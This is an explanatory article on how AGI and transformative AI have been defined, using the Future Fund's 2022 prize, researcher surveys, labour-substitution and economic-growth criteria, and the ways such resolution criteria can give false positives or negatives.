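# Definitions of AGI and criteria for judging whether it has been developed

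## The question and the 2022 prize that raised it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all cognitive work. A narrow system, by contrast, is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body, gives translation, protein structure prediction and game play as examples of such tasks. People who use the term AGI disagree about how many tasks a machine must do, how well and how cheaply it must do them, and whether it may have human help. They also disagree about whether to judge the machine by its abilities or by its effects on the world.

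Such vagueness is tolerable in conversation, but much less so in forecasts, prizes and contracts that depend on the arrival of AGI, because each needs a rule for deciding whether AGI has arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society, a research society with its own conference and journal on the subject, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists.

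Part of the trouble is that the term "AGI" covers at least two scales, breadth and level of intelligence. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, written for *Scientific American*, that the two vary independently. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, cares mainly about breadth and so dates AGI to when machines acquired language. Others set the bar by expert performance. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, and he judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. He notes that his definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

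The term dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human intelligence. They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could "replace human brains in tasks" from running a mine to planning a battle, so the idea of replacing human labour was there from the start. The phrase reached other researchers separately. According to Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 under the provisional title "Real AI" and wanted something less provocative. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial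 General Intelligence". Goertzel preferred this to "strong AI", which implied that existing systems were weak and already had another meaning in the philosophy of mind. The new term also recalled the "g factor", the general intelligence that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Springer published the book in 2005 by Goertzel's account, or in 2007 according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years after adopting the term. He admitted that "general" was an awkward word, since no real system will be good at everything.

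### Resolution criteria and how they fail

Resolution criteria are the conditions that settle a forecasting question, bet or contract as yes or no. The parties write them in advance to avoid later disputes about who was right. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, drew up a set that could serve for AGI. They listed ten substantially different tasks and, as the AGI Society reports, agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

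A criterion usually substitutes for something harder to observe, so it can be met when that thing is absent or unmet when it is present. Suppose two friends bet on whether a third will learn Spanish within a year, and agree to settle the bet by whether she passes a particular exam. If she memorises the past papers and passes but still cannot order a meal in Spanish, the bet resolves yes even though she has not learned the language, which is a false positive. If she moves to Seville and learns Spanish by talking to her neighbours all day but never takes the exam, the bet resolves no, which is a false negative.

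Changing a criterion to fix one kind of error tends to introduce the other. If the friends also count six months' residence in Spain, they correctly include the woman in Seville but wrongly include every expatriate who speaks only English. The memorised exam has a close counterpart in AI. IEEE warns that test material can leak into a system's training data, so a high benchmark score may be weaker evidence than it seems.

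### The prize

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-making arm of the foundation attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would improve its views on AI. Nick Beckstead explained in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022) that the fund's interest in AI rested on difficult judgement calls, which it thought outsiders had not examined closely enough. Hundreds of millions of dollars depended on these calls, so the fund wanted to know quickly if they were wrong. It assigned probabilities to three propositions and would pay anyone whose published analysis shifted one of them far enough.

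| Proposition | The fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI will be developed by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will be developed by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% (no upper threshold) | no prize of this size |
| If AGI comes by 2070, loss of control of it will end humanity or drastically curtail its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

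The fund would also award smaller sums for work that informed it without moving it past a threshold, including $200,000 for an analysis good enough to become the standard reference or critique on one of the questions. The fund's staff would judge the entries, and as a check on them, a panel of superforecasters (people with unusually good records on shorter-term predictions) could recommend awards for entrants the staff had passed over.

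The contest's definition of AGI had to be good enough to settle a bet, even though winners didn't have to wait until 2043 to collect their prizes. The probabilities were Beckstead's own, and he called them "fair betting odds", meaning he would be roughly indifferent between the two sides of a bet at those odds. At 20%, a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2043, and nothing otherwise, is worth $20 to him. That price makes sense only if the buyer and seller would agree, when the time came, on whether the ticket pays.

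The wording could also have decided who won. Suppose an entrant persuades the fund that machines able to do nearly every job have an 8% chance of arriving by 2043, and everyone accepts a further 4% chance that AI reshapes or wrecks the world by some other route. The fund's probability of AGI would be 12% if the other routes count and 8% if they don't, and only the second is below the 10% threshold for the $500,000 prize. The organisers seem to have expected problems like this, because they reserved the right to clarify any conditions that were unclear or had "wacky unintended results".

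The prizes lapsed when FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's team resigned. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, another large funder of work on AI risk, ran a smaller successor with $225,000 in prizes and its own definition of AGI.

### From labour to effects

Beckstead's definition begins with an imagined world in which cheap AI can fully replace human labour. For any human and any job that human can do, some computer program can do the same job for $25 an hour or less (about $50,000 for a working year of 2,000 hours). Different programs can do different jobs, so one might keep a firm's accounts and another might design its products. In this world, there are companies in which AI systems do all the work, including management.

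A definition could say only that AGI exists when such programs exist. Checking would mean comparing programs with workers, job by job, on the quality and cost of their work. That would be laborious, and people would disagree about particular jobs, but it would be clear what to compare.

The Future Fund's definition goes further. Beckstead next asked how large an economic transformation would follow in the imagined world. He guessed that it would be "pretty large" and let entrants make whatever assumptions seemed right to them. The fund would treat AGI as having arrived once AI systems "power a comparably profound transformation" to the one in the imagined world, whether economic or of some other kind. The $25 programs therefore serve only as a standard of comparison, and AGI could arrive under this definition without anyone building them. How profound the change must be is a matter of opinion.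 The closest the announcement comes to giving a figure is a remark elsewhere that AI able to automate scientific and technological discovery could lead to economic growth "well over 10% per year".

Beckstead loosened the definition again with two caveats. He allowed that AI might bring about a comparable transformation without being able to fill every job, and gave emotional support as an example of work that might stay with people. He also thought that PASTA would probably qualify. PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", is the writer Holden Karnofsky's term for AI that takes over the work of research and invention, regardless of what else it can do.

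Beckstead also warned that gross world product, the total output of the world economy, might stop meaning what it usually means if events became strange enough. Economists would normally look for a transformation of this size in that figure, but he asked entrants to think about the "overall level of weirdness" and not to fix on any one statistic. For example, human extinction, or a drastic and lasting limit on what humanity can become, "automatically counts", even though it may never show up as rapid growth.

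The fund had good reason to want that clause, since a criterion based only on growth would not be met even if AI had killed everyone, the outcome the fund was worried about. It was just as reasonable to drop the requirement of complete substitution, because the fund would be just as concerned about a world transformed by AI if counsellors still had work. But these changes turned a definition about what machines can do, based on comparing programs with workers, into one about what happens to the world. The transformation test, including its extinction clause, links the machines to that outcome only by the verb "power".

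That verb can be read in more than one way. On a weak reading, AI powers a change if the change would not have happened without it, which makes AI a but-for cause. On a stronger reading, AI must do most of the work, or do it without people steering. Beckstead's definition does not choose between these readings, and the choice matters for mixed cases, where AI systems and human decisions together produce an effect that neither would have produced alone, so both the AI and the people are but-for causes. The $25 test leaves little room for mixed cases, because the program does the job in place of the person, but they are hard to exclude under the transformation test.

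A reader of the announcement noticed this and put two cases to the organisers. In one, somebody uses AI to create a synthetic virus that they could not have made otherwise, and the virus wipes out humanity or drastically curtails its future. The reader's instinct was that AGI had not been developed in this case, since it involves only narrow AI and a human being. Yet AI was indispensable to the extinction, and extinction automatically counts. The answer depends on autonomy, the degree to which a system acts without human help or direction, and here a person formed the plan and carried it out.

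The reader's other case was a company that employs both people and a large number of AI technologies, and that brings about a profound transformation, economic or otherwise. No single AI system in the company need be impressive. The question is whether the systems together must be as general as a single AGI, meaning able to do or learn to do as broad a range of tasks, before AGI counts as having been developed. The reader assumed that they should, and worried that the definition as written would be met even if they fell well short.

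## AGI defined by substitution for human labour

One common kind of definition says that AGI exists when AI can do people's work. Beckstead's definition, with its programs at $25 an hour, is one version. In general, these definitions require AI to do every job or task in some set at a stated quality and cost, unaided (without human help during the task). They differ over the set, the quality, the cost and some less obvious choices.

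### One program or many

One of these choices is the order of the words "every" and "some". It is true that every child has some woman as a mother, but false that some woman is the mother of every child. The same difference arises with programs and jobs. Write D(*p*, *j*) for "program *p* does job *j* at the required quality and cost". There are then two possible definitions:

- ∀*j* ∃*p* D(*p*, *j*): for every job, there is some program that does it.
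- ∃*p* ∀*j* D(*p*, *j*): there is some program that does every job.

A single program that could do every job would be general and could replace all human workers, but replacing all workers does not require a general program. Suppose an economy has a thousand kinds of job and firms build a separate program for each, so that the payroll program, for example, cannot draft a contract. Employers could then replace every worker, even though each program is a narrow system that can do only one job.

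Beckstead chose the weaker definition. In his imagined world, the program that does a given job is "not necessarily the same one every time", so the thousand narrow programs would be enough if together they covered every job. The reader with the company example wanted this breadth, but the transformation test does not require it.

The two definitions may be closer in practice than the thousand programs suggest, because some jobs are broad. Running a company can mean dealing with a lawsuit one week and a failed supplier the next, and nobody can list the problems in advance. Beckstead's imagined world includes companies with AI managers, so some of its programs would need to handle a wide range of problems, even if none could do everything.

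Open Philanthropy (2023) takes an intermediate position. For the contest that succeeded the Future Fund's, it took AGI to mean something like AI that people can "quickly and affordably" train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". On a natural reading, one system must be able to learn nearly every task, but each trained copy may do only one. A thousand programs, each built by a separate team over ten years, would satisfy Beckstead's wording but not Open Philanthropy's.

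### The other choices

The best-known labour-substitution definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in a briefing on AGI by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models). Two more come from a series of surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts has run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) says that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and that "full automation of labour" exists when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

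| Definition | Work covered | Quality | Cost | One program or many | Built, or only possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future Fund's $25 standard | every job a human can do | "the same job" | $25 an hour or less | many allowed | built |
| OpenAI charter | most economically valuable work | better than humans | not stated | unclear ("systems") | built |
| Open Philanthropy contest | nearly all valuable tasks | not stated | roughly human cost or less | one system that can learn them | system built, training possible |
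| HLMI | every task | better than human workers | less than human workers | unclear ("machines") | possible |
| Full automation of labour | every occupation | better than human workers | less than human workers | many allowed | possible |

These definitions differ in how much work AI must be able to do. Under the charter, AI could be unable to do nearly half of all valuable work and still count as AGI, and which half depends on how work is measured. Cleaning and driving weigh more if it is measured in hours, and law and finance weigh more if it is measured in wages. If AI must do "every" task, a single task that machines cannot do is enough to delay AGI. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes a scenario in which there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, and the share of tasks that machines cannot do (or that people choose not to automate) keeps shrinking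 but never reaches zero. In that scenario, AI would eventually do "nearly all" tasks but never every task.

None of the five definitions excludes physical work, but METR's own definition reserves "AGI" for AI that automates "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level". Definitions that include physical work and those that exclude it could give dates many years apart. Korinek thinks robots able to do any human task will probably take more than five years, although he expects AGI to design them if people have not managed it by then. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues thought AI would probably be able to fold laundry within ten years, but they gave 17 years for wiring a new house.

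How a contest entrant reads "tasks" could affect her probability of AGI more than any argument about computing. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that software will be able to do all desk work by 2043 and, if that happens, a 25% chance that robots will be cheap enough to do the rest. Her probability of AGI is 40% if "tasks" means desk work and 10% if it includes physical work such as plumbing. Members of Open Philanthropy's judging panel gave probabilities from about 10% to about 45%, so different readings alone could explain nearly all of their disagreement. The organisers knew that their wording was loose. They said they were really interested in the potential existential threat from advanced AI, and they welcomed essays about related notions such as human-level AI.

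"Better than human workers" could mean better than a typical worker in the job or better than the best one. METR requires expert-level performance. Beckstead's phrase "any human who can do any job", taken literally, includes the world's best surgeon, though he probably did not intend a comparison with each individual.

Judging a program's cost against a fixed price gives different results from comparing it with wages, for both low-paid and highly paid jobs. If people earn $15 an hour for a job and a program does it for $25, the program passes Beckstead's fixed-price test even though no employer would save money by using it. A program that did a surgeon's work for $60 an hour would fail the test despite costing far less than the surgeon.

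Comparing the cost of machines with wages is problematic because wages respond to competition from machines. In Korinek's baseline scenario for AGI, machines can do all work within 20 years, wages collapse shortly before that point, and labour and computing power afterwards earn equal returns. People would then cost roughly as much as the machines that could replace them, so the machines would no longer work "more cheaply than human workers", and HLMI, taken literally, might not exist in a fully automated economy. A resolution criterion can avoid this problem by using wages from a particular year.

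Finally, a definition may require either that AI be able to do the work or that employers actually use it to do so. For both questions, Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Employers may use AI for far less work than it could do. Korinek lists several reasons why they would keep people in jobs that machines could do. Firms need time to build and distribute the machines, customers often have long-standing relationships with the people who serve them, and the law requires judges and company officers to be natural persons.

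A criterion based on adoption would therefore resolve late, but a judge could settle it by looking at payrolls. Feasibility can be hard to establish when nobody has tried. One of Korinek's examples is antique clock restoration, a small trade in which much of the knowledge is implicit, so a machine would have to learn it through training and practice. If no firm thinks the market is worth entering, nobody will build a clock-restoring program, and Beckstead's standard will not be met. Open Philanthropy's wording would require only that somebody could train one quickly and cheaply, and a judge would have to estimate whether that was so.

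### How much the wording moves forecasts

In every round of the AI Impacts survey, researchers have expected full automation of labour more than half a century later than HLMI, even though the two look almost equivalent. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines can do every occupation once they can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year by which the researchers' combined forecast reaches a 50% chance of each. The combined forecast is the average of probability curves fitted to each respondent's estimates.

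| Survey taken in | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the figure of 2138 as 122 years from the time of the survey. AI Impacts conducted the newest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. About 10% of the researchers invited had replied, according to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because AI Impacts finds its respondents through academic publications and those companies now publish less. The dates in the last row may therefore be out of date or differ from what people at those companies would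 say. These problems don't explain the gap between the two columns, since the same kinds of researcher answered both questions at the same time.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people who expected a disruption could allow for it in their answer to the other question. Some respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Some may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would actually have replaced all workers.

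The questions also came in different contexts. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). This is some evidence against the explanation based on physical work, because respondents who were thinking mainly of robots would probably have named more manual jobs, such as plumbing and roofing.

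Naming an occupation that would be automated late could itself have had a large effect on respondents' forecasts. It made them think about a hard case, and a claim about every occupation can be no more likely than its hardest case. Respondents asked about HLMI had no such prompt and may have pictured machines that were good at tasks in general. If so, the later date is closer to what both definitions literally require, and the earlier date is closer to a forecast for "most tasks". The survey cannot confirm this because nobody answered the HLMI question after the same exercise.

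The two forecasts are also much closer for early dates than for late ones. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037. The format of a question also affects the forecasts, even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The combined answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

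People who cite such forecasts sometimes change the definition without noticing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, mentions the gap in the 2023 survey as an example of how framing affects answers, but describes HLMI as machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is a much easier milestone than the survey's, which specifies "every" rather than "most", requires machines to outperform humans rather than match them, and includes a condition on cost. Anyone who applied the survey's 2047 forecast to the easier milestone would probably expect it too late.

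### Measuring substitution directly

One can also give AI some of the work that people do and ask experienced workers to evaluate the results. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They derived more than 6,000 text-based tasks that a language model could in principle attempt from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. Workers with experience of such tasks then made over 60,000 evaluations of the models' output.

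In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take a person around an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded at more than 70%. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. They also found that models had mostly improved steadily across many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. This makes the economy of a thousand specialist programs look less likely, at least for written work.

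Success rates of this kind fall short of the definitions above. Mertens and colleagues project success at "minimally sufficient quality", whereas the charter and HLMI require AI to do better than people. The projection also covers only tasks that suit a language model, so 97% of those tasks would be a smaller share of all work, and a much smaller share in mainly manual occupations.

A system that can do each of a job's tasks separately may still fail at the whole job. Suppose a job requires ten tasks in a row, a failure in any of them spoils the result, and failures are independent. A system that succeeds at each task 70% of the time completes the whole job 0.7¹⁰ of the time, or about 3%. At 88% per task it completes 28%, and at 97% it completes 74%. Errors in real work usually do less damage, because people notice and correct them, and a good AI system could do this too. But because failures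 can accumulate in this way, a criterion about jobs can remain unmet for years after AI does well on a test of tasks.

### Jobs that change as machines take over tasks

A labour criterion also has to account for the way jobs change as parts of them are automated. When software takes over an accountant's bookkeeping, the accountant may spend the time advising clients, and the job then consists largely of things the software cannot do. If this happens throughout the economy, AI could take over a great deal of work and still be unable to do most of the jobs that exist at any given moment, because the jobs it can do tend to disappear. A criterion that refers to current jobs could therefore give a false negative for a long time.

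The usual reply is to fix the list at a particular date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports another survey of machine learning researchers, defined human-level machine intelligence as the ability to do "every or almost every task humans are able to do currently". The word "currently" fixes the list at late 2019, when the survey took place, so later changes in accountants' work do not change which tasks count.

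A fixed list of tasks can also produce the opposite error, counting narrow systems as AGI. If the criterion had been written in a country where most people worked on the land, and had required machines to do "most" of the work people then did, driverless ploughs and harvesters would have met it. Requiring "every" task on the list avoids this error, because the country also had judges, midwives and playwrights, but a single task that machines can't do would then again be enough to keep the criterion from being met.

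Part of the objection is that people can learn work that did not exist when they were born, and no fixed list of tasks tests that ability. Open Philanthropy's wording comes closer to capturing it, because AI that people can quickly and cheaply train for nearly any valuable task would not fall far behind when the tasks change. But this criterion is harder to judge, since it depends on what AI could learn as well as on what it can already do.

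### Work that people want from other people

Korinek gives examples of jobs that may stay with people however capable machines become. Parents may want a human to look after their children, and clients may prefer a therapist who can really share their pain. Football supporters would be less impressed by a team of superhuman robots than by human players, and many religions require a person to perform certain rites. He adds that deciding whether AI behaves in accordance with human values may need a human judge. If a definition of AGI requires machines to replace people in every job, it might never be met because of these cases, even if machines were better than people at everything else.

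The organisers of the surveys and contests anticipated this. Beckstead allowed emotional support to remain with people, and Grace and colleagues told their respondents to ignore aspects of work "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", giving jury membership as the example. Deciding which advantages are intrinsic is harder. Korinek distinguishes preferences rooted in human nature from a lack of trust in machines, which he expects to fade with time and experience. He thinks even the deeper preferences may weaken, because people who insist on a human therapist will have to give up more and more quality as the machines improve. A patient who refuses an AI therapist today could be doing so for either reason, and may not know which.

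Korinek also expects doctors, lawyers and financial advisers to become a "human veneer" for AI, passing on its conclusions because their own judgement would often make those conclusions worse. By a criterion based on employment, AI would not have replaced such a doctor. But the instruction used by Grace and colleagues refers to aspects of a job rather than whole jobs, so a judge could set aside the patient's wish to hear the news from a person and compare only the diagnoses. This method works well for medicine, but it works badly for ballet because little is left to compare if the judge ignores that the dancer is human.

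The exception can also excuse real failures. If an AI tutor is bad at teaching small children, its makers could say that small children need a human teacher, and this would be hard to disprove. The parties to a bet can limit this by listing the excepted jobs at the start, before either side knows which jobs will be difficult for AI.

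## AGI defined by profound transformation

Meeting a labour-substitution definition is neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to change the world profoundly. People who care mainly about the size of the change have therefore defined AI by its effects, usually under the name "transformative AI". The Alignment Forum wiki entry *Transformative AI* says that "AGI" and "superintelligence" refer to abilities, whereas "transformative AI" refers to effects on human well-being. Strictly speaking, then, the term is an alternative to AGI, but in practice people often treat the two as the same. The Future Fund, for example, agreed to count a "comparably profound" transformation as the arrival of AGI.

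### Karnofsky's definition

Most later writers start from the definition in Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which defines transformative AI, "roughly and conceptually", as AI that precipitates a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was choosing causes for Open Philanthropy to fund, and he liked to begin by asking what the most significant developments in history were and whether anything in a given field could compare with them. He thought the answer was no for most fields, but that a comparable development in AI was a serious possibility.

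Since this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed version, under which AI is transformative if it meets any one of three conditions.

One condition is that AI systems must be able to do, unaided, everything human scientists would have to do to develop some other technology, and that technology must eventually become "widely credited" as the most significant driver of a transition on the required scale. Humans may still help in practice. For example, if AI could have invented cheap fusion power by itself but physicists joined in to speed up the work, the AI would still qualify, provided that fusion then transformed the world economy and got the credit for it. Karnofsky stipulated unaided ability to separate such systems clearly from the AI of 2016.

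Another condition is that AI can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or earned more than half of all wages. This is a labour-substitution definition with a fixed list of tasks, and AI could meet it without any transition taking place. Karnofsky included it because he thought AI with such broad abilities would probably be enough to transform the economy and would probably far surpass people in some fields.

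The remaining condition is met if surveillance, autonomous weapons or any other technology with AI at its centre becomes advanced enough to be the most significant driver of a transition on the same scale. Unlike the conditions on science and jobs, this one does not include the word "unaided". It also does not specify how many tasks the AI must be able to do.

Narrow systems used by people can therefore meet this definition. A government might use one program to recognise faces, another to transcribe telephone calls, and a third to flag people whose movements resemble those of known dissidents. Officials would decide whom to watch, and the police would make the arrests. Earlier governments that wanted to watch everybody needed an enormous staff to listen and read, but these programs would remove that limit. If governments everywhere adopted them and organised opposition disappeared for good,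 this could well be as significant a transition as the industrial revolution, and AI would have been its main driver even though each program could do only one thing. Karnofsky gave a leap in surveillance as one of his examples of transformative AI without AGI, though he said that whether it counted would depend on how events played out.

He had two reasons for wanting a term that covers systems lacking many human abilities. The benefits and risks of such systems might differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve a funder's attention. He also put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and that forecast depended on there being many routes to it, some of which don't involve reproducing most of what a human brain does. A narrower term would have made the forecast harder to defend. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, said in an interview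 with Filan (2021) that the term was also meant to avoid arguments over whether the AI would be a single program and whether it could feel or love.

Karnofsky called the detailed version "far from precise". He meant it to help readers imagine how they might judge for themselves whether transformative AI had arrived, not to settle bets. Neither version strictly implies the other.

### How large a transformation

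Muehlhauser (2019) wrote in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* that most people who encountered Karnofsky's rough definition took it to mean a much smaller change than Karnofsky intended. He suspected this was partly because of talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much more modest change. To show the difference, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed far more after the original industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or what people call the second and third industrial revolutions.

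*Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compared four existing definitions of transformative AI and found none precise enough for forecasting. One referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without saying which changes are radical, so it nearly defined "transformative" by a synonym. Two others, including Karnofsky's, avoided this by comparing the change with the industrial revolution, but left it unclear what would make a change comparable or how AI would cause it. The fourth, based on the share of economically useful work that AI takes over, gave only a lower bound. Consultants were also already calling the AI of the time "transformative".

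Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a technology transformative if it changes some important part of society in a way that is practically impossible to undo. Such changes need not be improvements or even important in themselves. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, is commonly thought to be a poor arrangement of keys, but too much now depends on it for anyone to replace it. The researchers grade irreversible changes by how extreme each change is and how much of society it affects. An early version of their paper has two grades, and a later version has three.

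| Grade | The change | Historical comparison | AI that might cause it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowly transformative | practically irreversible, mainly within one domain | nuclear weapons in warfare | drone swarms, AI surveillance |
| Transformative | practically irreversible, across most important aspects of life | electricity, the internal combustion engine | computers that people operate by ordinary speech, automated decision-making across many industries |
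| Radically transformative | also extreme enough to alter measures of human progress radically, or to reverse trends that seemed irreversible | the agricultural and industrial revolutions | systems that together can replace most current jobs |

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" belongs in the bottom row, so two people can use the same term for impacts a grade apart. A forecaster who expects AI to matter as much as electricity should predict transformative AI in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense, but may well not expect it in Karnofsky's.

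These grades describe how broad a technology's effects are, which is different from how general the system is. A steam engine does little except turn heat into motion, yet it changed mining, textiles and transport. People can also disagree about how to grade a particular technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone class AI surveillance as narrowly transformative, but accept that others could rank it higher if it led to lasting authoritarianism.

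### Growth thresholds

Transformation can be measured by economic growth. Cotra told Filan that by transformative AI she meant software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) defined "explosive growth" as growth of 30% a year and reported that Cotra's threshold was about 20–30%. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, suggested a lower figure in a 2025 interview with Patel (*Satya Nadella*): "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%."

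An economy that grows at a constant annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Output after ten years, if it is 100 today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% (roughly the average since 1900) | 23.4 | 134 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 259 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 619 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 1,379 |

After five years of 10% annual growth, the economy would be a little over one and a half times its present size. At 30%, it would be nearly four times as large. Davidson illustrates the faster case with electrification, which took Britain and the United States about 70 years, from 1880 to 1950, and would have taken seven at that pace.

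Both thresholds are well above growth rates during the industrial revolution, which averaged below 3% a year. Nadella called his figures "Industrial Revolution type of growth", which is wrong if he meant it literally. The comparison works better if it refers to how much growth sped up. According to Davidson, the world economy took hundreds of years to double before about 1700 and 20 to 30 years by 1900. If doubling times fell roughly tenfold then, another tenfold fall would bring them down to two or three years, which is about how long doubling takes at the 30% threshold.

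High thresholds also make it harder for narrow systems to qualify. Davidson uses the example of giving excellent laptops to workers. The first billion would raise output if they went to the people who would gain most from them, but after ten billion, another billion would make little difference because there would be too few people to use them. AI that could do anything a person does with a laptop would remove that limit. Davidson concludes that explosive growth would require AI able to replace people in most jobs, including research, starting businesses and running factories. If he is right, a 30% criterion indirectly tests for broad abilities, although many specialised programs might together provide them. His argument gives less reason to think that a 10% criterion tests for such abilities.

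A growth criterion also needs a minimum duration. If a pandemic cuts world output by 8% one year and the economy returns to its old trend the next, growth in the recovery year is about 15%. A criterion that required only one year of growth above 10% would then be met without any AI.

Even with a duration, these thresholds are very demanding. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts forecasts of more than 30% growth a year with the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will raise American output by less than 2% in total over ten years. Davidson gave explosive growth at least a 10% chance this century. He combined a more than 30% chance that human-level AI would arrive early enough with a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth would follow. Taking the lower bounds at face value, human-level AI is three times as likely to arrive early enough as explosive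 growth is to occur, so treating the two as the same event would hide a large difference.

In the interview, Nadella offered his benchmark as something to watch instead of AGI, and called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to declare that they had reached AGI. The press still treated the benchmark as a definition of AGI, and METR lists it as one, citing a news report headlined "True AGI Means 10% Economic Growth".

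### A verdict that comes only after the change

Nobody can observe a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution until much of it has happened. This is a problem for a funder who wants to prepare for transformative AI, and for a bet with a deadline. Suppose a laboratory builds the decisive system in 2041 and growth passes the threshold in 2046. A bet on whether transformative AI "will be developed by 2043" then has no clear answer, because the system was built before the deadline but its transformative effect came after it.

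Muehlhauser replies that an effect can be settled long before it is visible. He suggests that the consequences of the industrial revolution may have been practically guaranteed by 1810, although most of them came later. People betting on AGI could therefore wait for the transformation and then date the AI to the moment the transformation became inevitable. That date would be hard to fix, just as it would be hard for historians to say when the industrial revolution became unstoppable. Someone living in 1810 could not have known whether it had.

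Cotra's test could give an answer sooner. She calls a model transformative if dropping it into today's world would cause the economy to double within a couple of years and keep accelerating. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone similarly define their grades by a technology's "potential" to cause irreversible change, since nobody can be sure in advance that it will. Under these definitions, judges would not have to wait for the transformation, but they would have to predict whether it would happen, and the disagreement between Acemoglu and the forecasters of explosive growth suggests those predictions could differ widely.

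### What it means to drive a change

Every version of the definition gives AI a causal role in the transition, but the wording differs. In Karnofsky's rough version AI "precipitates" the transition, and in the detailed version it is the "most significant driver". The Future Fund's version uses "power". These terms are not equivalent, because AI could precipitate a transition without being its most significant driver.

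The industrial revolution is a poor guide to what these definitions mean. Historians have studied it for two centuries, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone report that there is still no consensus that the steam engine, or any other single technology, caused it. Clusters of technologies seem to have been responsible, perhaps together with other features of society. If AI's role in a future transition is equally disputed, perhaps no technology will ever be "widely credited" with it.

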